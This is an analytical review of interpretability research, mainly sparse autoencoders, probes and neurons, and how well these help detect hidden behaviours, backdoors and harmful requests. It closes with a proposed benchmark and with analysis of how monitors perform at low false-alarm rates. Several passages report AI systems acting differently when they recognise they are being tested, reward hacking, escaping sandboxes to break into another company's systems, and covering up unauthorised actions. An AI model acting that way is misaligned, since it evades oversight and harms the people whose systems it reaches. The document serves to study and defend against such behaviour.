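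SAEs clearly helped in one audit, of a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI when users brought up specific laws. Without extra tools, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it found the behaviour in eight, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy.

If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in less than 1% of such comparisons. But it could have occurred in any of 56 models, so chance could still explain it. The auditor's reasoning makes a real effect more likely. Even so, other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to success in 14 runs, and two of the tools with helpers led to success in 15.

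On the model that cheated on programming problems, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming. These were a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

A better SAE would not have solved that problem, because the relevant latents were already there. An auditor has to notice the right latent, guess what behaviour it might indicate and then design a test. If the auditor fails at any of these steps, good feature recovery does not help.

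While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used quick tests of whether a tool's output contained useful hints about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests didn't help the auditor, a problem they call the "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tools, and sometimes their output misled it. For instance, steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults.

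This makes it less likely that a synthetic benchmark can predict usefulness, because the quick tests used real models with real hidden behaviours and so were much closer to an audit than a score like MCC is. AuditBench includes no measure of feature recovery, and its main comparison used only one ready-made SAE, so we can't tell from it whether a better SAE would have raised the success rate. The gap may also narrow as auditors improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the team used it, and a stronger model might have made better use of the programming clue.

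### How training affects what auditors find

The best tools' success also depended partly on how the team had trained the models. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, perhaps because the tool has the model produce text like those documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model is most like a future system with a flaw that nobody planted.

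In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often is easier to find with any tool.

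Most existing test models get their flaw in a separate final round of training. Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing examples of the quirk into the data from a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise naturally. Quirks planted this way were often harder to find. They were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. The differences were large even between models that showed the quirk equally often, and no training method consistently produced the easiest models to audit across quirks and tools.

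Szablewski and colleagues' main results cover four tools, including activation oracles and steering. They also tried SAEs but left them out because they found "little valid signal" from them. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so SAEs might do better on larger ones. The study is still a reason for caution about any success rate in this section, since planting the same behaviour in a different way could have changed the rate substantially.

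It also makes a link between feature recovery and auditing harder to test. Suppose one SAE has a better synthetic score than another and also helps auditors more on models trained on documents. That advantage in auditing might not hold for models trained on conversations, and a researcher who tested only models trained on documents would not find out.

### Using a model's own neurons

A recent alternative needs neither labels nor an SAE. Between the layers where researchers usually read activations, a language model has blocks of neurons that add to the activation. Neuron $i$ has a strength $h_i$, which depends on the text, and a fixed output direction $o_i$. A block changes the activation $a$ to

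$$a + \sum_i h_i o_i$$

This looks much like an SAE's decoder, except that the directions are part of the model and nobody has to estimate them.

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons make more sense if you look at what they add to the activation. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is involved both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, which removes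 another reason for preferring SAEs.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. To detect a concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons without labelled examples, using descriptions of what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Methods that used labels also mostly did better in the SAE studies.

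Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used models with several kinds of planted problem, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the model's weights. Neurons are easy to match because they keep their places during fine-tuning. The same comparison is harder with SAEs, because SAEs trained separately on the two models may not learn the same latents.

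This method learns no directions, so a feature-recovery score has no obvious role in it. If neurons turn out to help auditors as much as SAE latents do, work on improving recovery would be hard to justify for auditing. The method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which the developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

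## How research groups changed their priorities

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Goodfire have all changed how they study the inside of language models since early 2025. DeepMind's decision was based partly on the experiments described above, so treating it as further evidence against SAEs would count those results twice. Anthropic was responding largely to other problems.

### DeepMind's decision in March 2025

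When Smith and colleagues reported their results on harmful intent, they also announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment" but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

Smith and colleagues found their probing results disheartening, but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Around the same time, other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Smith's team did not treat any one of these results as decisive, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more worried by how few positive results there were. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods. The few successes with clear comparisons mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular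 expression (a search pattern that programmers use).

The decision also depended on what the team had hoped for from SAEs. They thought the field's large investment made most sense if SAEs might transform every other kind of interpretability work. Once that seemed unlikely, they suspected the field had invested too much, even if SAEs were still useful in places.

They also doubted the goal of feature recovery itself. They were unsure whether a language model has a set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find. They also thought some important goals, such as explaining a mysterious failure or detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, might need only a decent approximation of what the model computes. If they are right, perfect recovery may be neither possible nor necessary on a real model. How much recovery each task requires would then matter more, and MCC and F1 scores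 don't measure that.

The team planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study model organisms of deception and models that reason at length before answering. They still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging, and said they might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on its core problems.

### The pragmatic programme

By September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had become pessimistic about the field's original aim. The podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

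*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) described how the team had changed over the past year. The team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works and had begun choosing problems that matter directly for making very capable AI safe and that suit its skills.

The team now measure progress with proxy tasks, which have objective scores and stand in for goals that nobody can measure yet. To decide whether a task is suitable, they ask whether success on it would make them more confident that they had moved towards the goal.

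Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers had a direction $v$ in the model's activations that stood for being tested, and they subtracted a multiple of it from each activation $a$:

$$a' = a - \alpha v$$

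The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda began with this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out. The experiment shows that researchers can fix a broken safety test without a full list of the model's features. It doesn't measure exactly how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and may have changed the model in other ways.

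Nanda and colleagues used their own work on SAEs as a cautionary example. They had spent much of 2024 on it, mostly trying to get better reconstruction from the same number of active latents. They found better designs, but nobody could say what an SAE with a somewhat smaller error would be able to do. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but it was unrealistic. They learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where their prediction turned out to be mostly false.

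*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those have failed. For monitoring a known problem, this means trying a linear probe before an SAE. The team also allow projects that start from curiosity, if they have a time limit and end by testing the result on a proxy task.

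SynthSAEBench gives clear feedback, as a proxy task should. But it is doubtful whether it passes the team's suitability test, because Chanin's large F1 gain on the benchmark has not yet led to a clearly better SAE for a language model. The benchmark came out in February 2026, too late to influence either of DeepMind's announcements.

DeepMind did not abandon SAEs. Machine Herald (2026) reports that it released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its open collection of SAEs, in December 2025. The release is consistent with the March decision, which concerned research on the method and left people free to use it. For monitoring, however, DeepMind's published work relies on probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes for Gemini that use the model's activations, without an SAE, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and Engels also co-wrote the pragmatic vision, and Engels had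 earlier worked on the study of 113 datasets.

Other researchers have taken up similar work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that the programme rewards the wrong work. Interpretability takes more effort than methods that look only at a model's outputs, but the post objects that both are judged by the same scores, so the work that survives is whatever beats the baselines, even if it explains little. A commenter on the original post similarly pointed out that nobody could have said beforehand what a theory of mechanics or evolution would be good for. Both objections would have some force if the whole field worked this way, but they are weaker against a company that needs a working monitor now and has good reason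 to choose it by its performance.

### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

Anthropic researchers kept developing SAEs long after DeepMind's decision. Their June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduces a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. For most of its history, the team had tried to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science on how models think and generalise. A complete explanation had proved difficult to reach, but Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to any particular method.

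Developers may soon learn less from reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's post, similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. A monitor that reads activations might catch what the written reasoning leaves out.

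Lindsey also points to incidents that need investigation, in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it.

Lindsey argues that it is more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Natural language autoencoders could be used for this because they translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Lindsey cautions that such monitoring is not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

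The caution seems justified, since natural language autoencoders often produce made-up details. If a tool wrongly mentioned deception at one token in a thousand, a harmless transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about ten false alarms. A monitor could ignore claims that don't recur over several neighbouring tokens, but it might then miss a brief sign of real deception. The critic of pragmatic interpretability also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. An SAE is better in this respect because an investigator can see exactly which latents fired and how strongly.

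Anthropic is also developing tools that work without a learned list of features. One of these, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To build it, researchers take many positions in a large sample of text, calculate how a small change in the activation at each one would affect the model's later computation, and average the results. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version. This version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and then mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The result is still a single linear map for each layer. It has no latents to match with planted features, so MCC and F1 don't apply.

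### Negative results and other pressures

The negative results clearly contributed to DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give SAE research lower priority, because Smith and colleagues cited them as the reason for it. If sparse SAE probes had performed better than linear probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the team would probably have kept improving SAEs.

By December 2025, the behaviour of the models themselves had given research groups a second reason to change their priorities. Nanda and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working as agents in complex environments, with long chains of reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, connects this with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. As far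 as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody examined the main model's internal activity during the incident or afterwards. Even an SAE with perfect feature recovery would have given investigators only a list of features for each token. They would still have had to work out what hundreds of agents were doing over many thousands of tokens.

Anthropic's reasons for changing its priorities would mostly still apply if SAEs had beaten linear probes in 2025. Models would still be solving more problems without writing down their reasoning, and companies would still have to explain incidents. But Anthropic might have relied more on SAEs for monitoring, so the evidence about SAEs probably affected its choice of tools more than its choice of problems.

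Goodfire has faced similar pressures. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident and presents probes that detect reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. But Goodfire's most provocative work in autumn 2026 was about the nature of neural networks, and would be important even if no one needed to monitor models.

### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

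Researchers began training SAEs because they thought superposition made individual neurons unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence.

Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and they thought the network had too few neurons, so each one came to represent several unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features. This time, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a larger one several neurons each covered a particular kind. The small networks weren't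 full of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts, which they should have been if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They had thought the network stored "car" this way so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

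He thinks most neurons that still seem to have several functions developed them through a series of small steps. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In many current models, a neuron's strength can be positive or negative, because it is the product of two readings of the activation $a$:

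$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot a)\,(u_i \cdot a), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first factor acts as a gate because SiLU stays close to zero for negative inputs. If the gate's reading is 3 and the other reading is −2, the strength is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output direction from the activation instead of adding it. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

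Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

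That last result is hard to explain unless the descriptions capture something real about what drives the neurons. The 95% is less impressive, because random text is easy to tell apart from text on a neuron's usual topic. A small average rise in loss can hide large changes in unusual cases. If the loss doubled on 2.9% of tokens, each with average loss to begin with, and stayed the same on all others, the average would rise by 2.9%. For safety work, those tokens might be the ones that matter.

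In the first part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap gave an example of weak tools making neurons look worse than they are. One neuron adds "John" to texts about both a password cracker and a Gospel, but its automatic description doesn't mention John because it is based only on what makes the neuron fire. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers. In the second part, they steered models with neurons about as well as with trained methods.

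### Objections to the neuron account

The sparsity figures came from a single model, so the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep if loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many for each token, or about 290,000 compared with about 14,000, based on the sizes of the two models. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read 290,000 of them to understand one token.

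testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model meets something new, so the author would like to see tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The SAE experiments give good reason to worry about this, since the "living room" latent failed on French translations. A neuron's description could be just as narrow.

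Some researchers at Anthropic still hold the older view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add a problem that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Different parts of a model pass information through activations with relatively few dimensions, so their connections have to overlap. Two components can therefore appear strongly connected in the model's weights even if they never work together on real text, and an investigator who traced that connection would be explaining an interaction that does not occur.

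### What this would mean for synthetic benchmarks

Goodfire's argument still leaves a need for overlapping directions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its own output direction to activations with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 directions per dimension, compared with about 21 in SynthSAEBench. Even if each neuron had exactly one function, the activations that SAEs take as input would still be sums of far more directions than dimensions, as they are in the benchmark.

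However, if neurons are the natural units of a model, a high MCC would show that an SAE is good at finding directions that anyone with access to the model's weights can look up without one.

The benchmark's sparsity would also be unrealistic, at least for models that compute all their neurons on every token. In SynthSAEBench, about 0.2% of the features are active at a time, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20% of its neurons. No method can recover the independent strengths of those 290,000 neurons from the model's 5,376-dimensional activations. Mixture-of-experts models may be closer to the benchmark, because they skip most of their neurons on any given token.

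SAEs might still be useful as summaries. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. If hundreds of neurons together produce one concept, a single latent that stands for the whole group would be much easier to read. A synthetic benchmark for this purpose would have to plant groups of directions that act together and check whether the SAE finds each group. The standard SynthSAEBench configuration has families of related features, but it scores an SAE on individual features.

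### The case for better SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso responded to the negative results by trying to improve SAEs, since their benchmark suggests that at least part of the problem lies in the SAEs and their training. Chanin's audit of SAEBench suggests that poor measurement has also made progress harder.

Smith and colleagues did not rule out this view. They wrote that it is extremely hard to tell the fundamental problems of SAEs from the fixable ones, and synthetic data can help with this. For example, an experimenter can plant "dog" and "golden retriever" features in the data, see whether the "dog" latent misses retrievers, change the training and check again. In an SAE trained on a language model, the same latent might miss retrievers because of absorption or because the model has no general feature for dogs. Smith and colleagues recommended projects that take one known problem, find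 its cause and confirm that a change fixes it. They considered Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change that greatly reduced absorption, an encouraging example. They were also interested in ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

Smith and colleagues also found a problem with the usual interpretability score, which averages over randomly chosen latents. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 clear latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens, and 100 obscure ones that each fire on 20%. Since 99% of its latents are clear, it would score well. But on a typical token about 20 clear latents and 20 obscure ones are active, so someone reading the SAE's output would be confused half the time. They therefore tried weighting each latent by how often it fires. The weighted score would not suit an auditor looking for a rare latent, because rare latents would hardly affect it.

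These are good reasons not to give up on dictionary learning, but they don't show that a safety team should make it a priority. Better recovery would not remove accidental cues from a dataset or make an auditor follow up a clue, and probes already work for many known problems. The work may suit small academic groups better, because experiments on synthetic data are cheap. Someone will still have to fund proper tests on language models to find out whether the improvements carry over.

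## How to build a benchmark that predicts usefulness

A direct test would measure how well each of many SAE methods recovers planted features and how much each helps with safety tasks. No published study appears to have done this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* comes closest, but it uses only artificial data. A few researchers have worked with real networks for which they know part of the ground truth.

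### Networks that play board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models that play board games. One was trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games, and the other on those of 20 million random Othello games. Neither was shown the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position from both models' activations, so the models must represent it internally.

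Anyone can work out the true position from the moves, so researchers know much of what these models should represent without planting anything. For chess, the team listed 768 properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as a white knight on f3. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property and averaged its F1 over all properties:

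$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\, \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, and latent $i$ counts as firing when its value is above a fraction $t$ of its maximum. A property that no latent detects lowers this score but not the average F1 in SynthSAEBench.

For board reconstruction, the team looked for latents that were right about some property at least 95% of the time they fired. They then tried to rebuild the positions in 1,000 new games from those latents alone. These are the best scores they obtained:

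| | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Together, the latents encode most of the position, but few properties have an accurate latent of their own. A latent might fire only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. Whenever it fires, there is a knight on f3, but it misses every position that has the knight without the pawn. Coverage is closer to the situation of an auditor who reads latents one at a time, while reconstruction is closer to that of a classifier that combines them.

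SAEs trained on random models did very badly on the game test, although they score about as well as ordinary SAEs on the usual interpretability measures. The text of a game doesn't state the position, so an SAE can't easily get it from the wording. Coverage also showed that SAEs with 8,192 latents were better than those with 4,096, a difference the usual measures didn't detect.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of properties reflects their own ideas about chess, and that they didn't test whether the latents are useful for anything further. Researchers could extend this work by planting a flaw in the chess model, such as playing badly whenever Black has a bishop on a certain square, and asking auditors to find it. They could then get both a recovery score and an auditing score from the same small model. But a trigger on a chessboard is far simpler than most behaviour safety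 researchers worry about.

### References built from labels

For ordinary language, researchers can use labels to build a reference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, should complete with "Mary". To do so, the model has to know which name appears once, which appears twice and which comes first. The team used labels to compute a vector for each possible value of these attributes, so that an activation is roughly the average activation $\bar{a}$ plus three vectors:

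$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{once: Mary}} + u_{\text{twice: John}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

They checked that the model could still do the task when these sums replaced its activations, and that swapping one vector for another could change its answer. They then used this supervised dictionary as a standard for SAEs. In one test, they removed some latents from a sentence's activation, added latents from another sentence, and counted how many changes it took to make the model give a different name. The latents didn't have to match the team's three attributes, or even have a clear meaning.

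In the 2024 preprint, SAEs performed worse than the supervised dictionary. When two attributes had slightly different magnitudes, the SAEs tended to learn only the larger one. They also split attributes that have only two values across many latents. The version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda published in 2025 includes newer designs, such as TopK, which were competitive with the supervised dictionary. Results for one generation of SAEs may therefore not hold for later designs.

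This improvement is consistent with SynthSAEBench, where the standard SAE had a much lower F1 than BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK. But comparing so few designs can't establish a correlation, and completing a sentence with the right name isn't a safety task.

Models with planted behaviours make the task more realistic, but the experimenter knows only the behaviour, not how the model represents it. Nanda and colleagues are still excited about SAE research that uses auditing games to measure progress, but they hold work on artificial test models to a higher standard because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

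### The missing measurement

| Study | Known by construction | Real model? | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | All features and when they fire | No | Linear probes | Recovery |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, synthetic test | All features and when they fire | No | Other SAE designs | Recovery |
| The same paper, language models | Task labels | Yes | SAEs with random parts | Task |
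| Chanin's audit, synthetic part | All features and task labels | No | Perfect and broken SAEs | Both |
| Board games | Position on the board | Yes, small | Linear probes, random model | Partial recovery |
| Supervised dictionaries | Names and their order | Yes, small | Supervised features | Task |
| Harmful intent | Label of each prompt | Yes | Linear probes | Task |
| 113 probing datasets | Label of each text | Yes | Five standard classifiers | Task |
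| AxBench | Concept in each text | Yes | Prompting, supervised directions | Task |
| AuditBench | Planted behaviour | Yes | Auditor without the tool | Task |

Only Chanin's audit scored the same SAEs on both full recovery and tasks, and that part of the audit didn't use a language model. Combining results from different rows doesn't substitute for scoring the same SAEs on both, because the studies trained their SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs came first in one team's comparison on SynthSAEBench data and last in another's.

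### A proposed test

Nobody has run the test proposed here. An SAE trained on synthetic activations can't be used on a language model, so the test has to compare methods for making SAEs. A method is a complete recipe, including the SAE's design, the training procedure and a rule for choosing L0. The experimenter uses each method to train one SAE on synthetic data and another on a language model's activations, without adjusting the method in between. All methods use the same layer, number of latents and training data.

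The experimenter should choose one synthetic score and publish every method's result on it before anyone runs the safety tasks. If they tried ten unrelated scores afterwards, there would be a 40% chance that at least one correlated significantly with the tasks by luck.

Coverage would be better than average F1, with separate results for common and rare features. If an SAE has 4,096 latents that each detect a different feature with an F1 of 0.88, its average F1 is 0.88, but with 16,384 planted features its coverage could be as low as 0.22. The scores should also come from several generators with different settings, since nobody knows which settings are realistic.

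The safety tasks need data that nobody used for development. Kramár and colleagues set a good example for monitoring. All their test sets differ in kind from the training and validation data, and they include harmless security questions that resemble attacks. For auditing, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours, and their overall success rates include those models. A stricter test would exclude all six behaviours.

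A benchmark should compare SAEs with linear probes, attention probes, classifiers that read only the text, and language models that classify prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends giving supervised probes the same information as the SAE. For auditing, the comparison should include an auditor with no extra tool and one with the best tool that works only by prompting the model.

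SAEs with random parts would show how much each task depends on the learned directions. Experimenters can't build a perfect SAE for a real model, but they can imitate one in an audit. They know the planted behaviour, so they can train a probe to detect it, hide the probe among the SAE's latents, and describe it using the usual automatic process. If auditors don't find the behaviour more often with the probe added, better feature recovery is unlikely to help them, and there is little point in comparing SAE methods on that task. This experiment would take little work, so it is worth running first.

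The main result would be the rank correlation between synthetic scores and task scores, calculated separately for monitoring and auditing. The SAEs' gain over the baselines matters just as much. Suppose the SAEs catch between 40% and 70% of harmful requests, in exactly the order of their synthetic scores, while a linear probe catches 85%. The benchmark then ranks the SAEs perfectly, but there is no reason to use any of them as a monitor.

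### How many methods the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

methods. If $r$ is 0.5, the denominator is 0.549 and $n$ is about 29. If $r$ is 0.3, the denominator is 0.310 and $n$ is about 85. Rank correlations need slightly more, about 31 and 90.

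Even testing 29 methods would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.73. Testing 85 methods to detect a correlation of 0.3 may not be worthwhile, because a correlation that weak is of little practical use. If you picked two methods at random, the one with the better synthetic score would do better on the task about 60% of the time, compared with about 67% for a correlation of 0.5.

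The methods also have to be reasonably independent. Chanin's 35 synthetic SAEs are five designs, each at seven levels of L0. If the design determined both scores and L0 made no difference, the 35 SAEs would amount to five data points. With five points, the correlation between the two rankings is statistically significant only if they match perfectly or are exactly reversed.

Comparing very different SAE designs can also make a benchmark look better than it is. Chanin found that the usual scores ranked four very different SAEs in broadly similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for four versions of a single design. Researchers often have to choose between similar versions, so the proposed test should also report correlations within each design.

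### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor checks a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That makes 90 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. Its F1 is 0.15, but it would be 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.999, the same as the linear probe for harmful intent. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 74 hits and 100 false alarms.

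Monitors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of harmful requests at low false-alarm rates. Suppose one monitor ranks 95% of harmful requests above every harmless one but scores the other 5% no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.975, and it catches 95% of harmful requests with almost no false alarms. If a second monitor has the same AUROC, but its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions with equal variance, it catches only about 38% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

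Averaging F1 over latents can also hide the failure of a latent that a monitor depends on. If 4,000 latents have an F1 of 0.95 and another 96 have an F1 of zero, the average is still 0.93.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found similar problems in real monitors. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. Another was meant to predict when an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at its 5% threshold. In the same test, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%.

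False alarms also add up when an agent takes many steps. If a monitor checks ten steps of a harmless task, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The benchmark should therefore count false alarms per task or conversation, and the experimenter should set the threshold beforehand on separate data. One simple rule is to take the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, one needs

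$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 tasks for a rate of 5%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The tasks must be independent, so a hundred steps from one conversation count as one task.

A threshold can also stop working when a developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold but had little effect on AUROC. The proposed test should therefore repeat the measurement on an updated model without changing the SAE, the probe or the threshold.

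The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, less than 10% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. With such a second check, 1,000 false alarms per million requests might be acceptable, but that could be too many if every alarm blocked a customer or went to a human reviewer.

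I would report the share of harmful requests that a monitor catches at two or three false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

 

### Scoring an audit

AuditBench counts an audit as a success if any of ten guesses is right, so it doesn't penalize the nine others for being wrong. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, so it also doesn't penalize an auditor who reports one in every model. In practice, a false positive can delay a release or make a team investigate a problem that doesn't exist.

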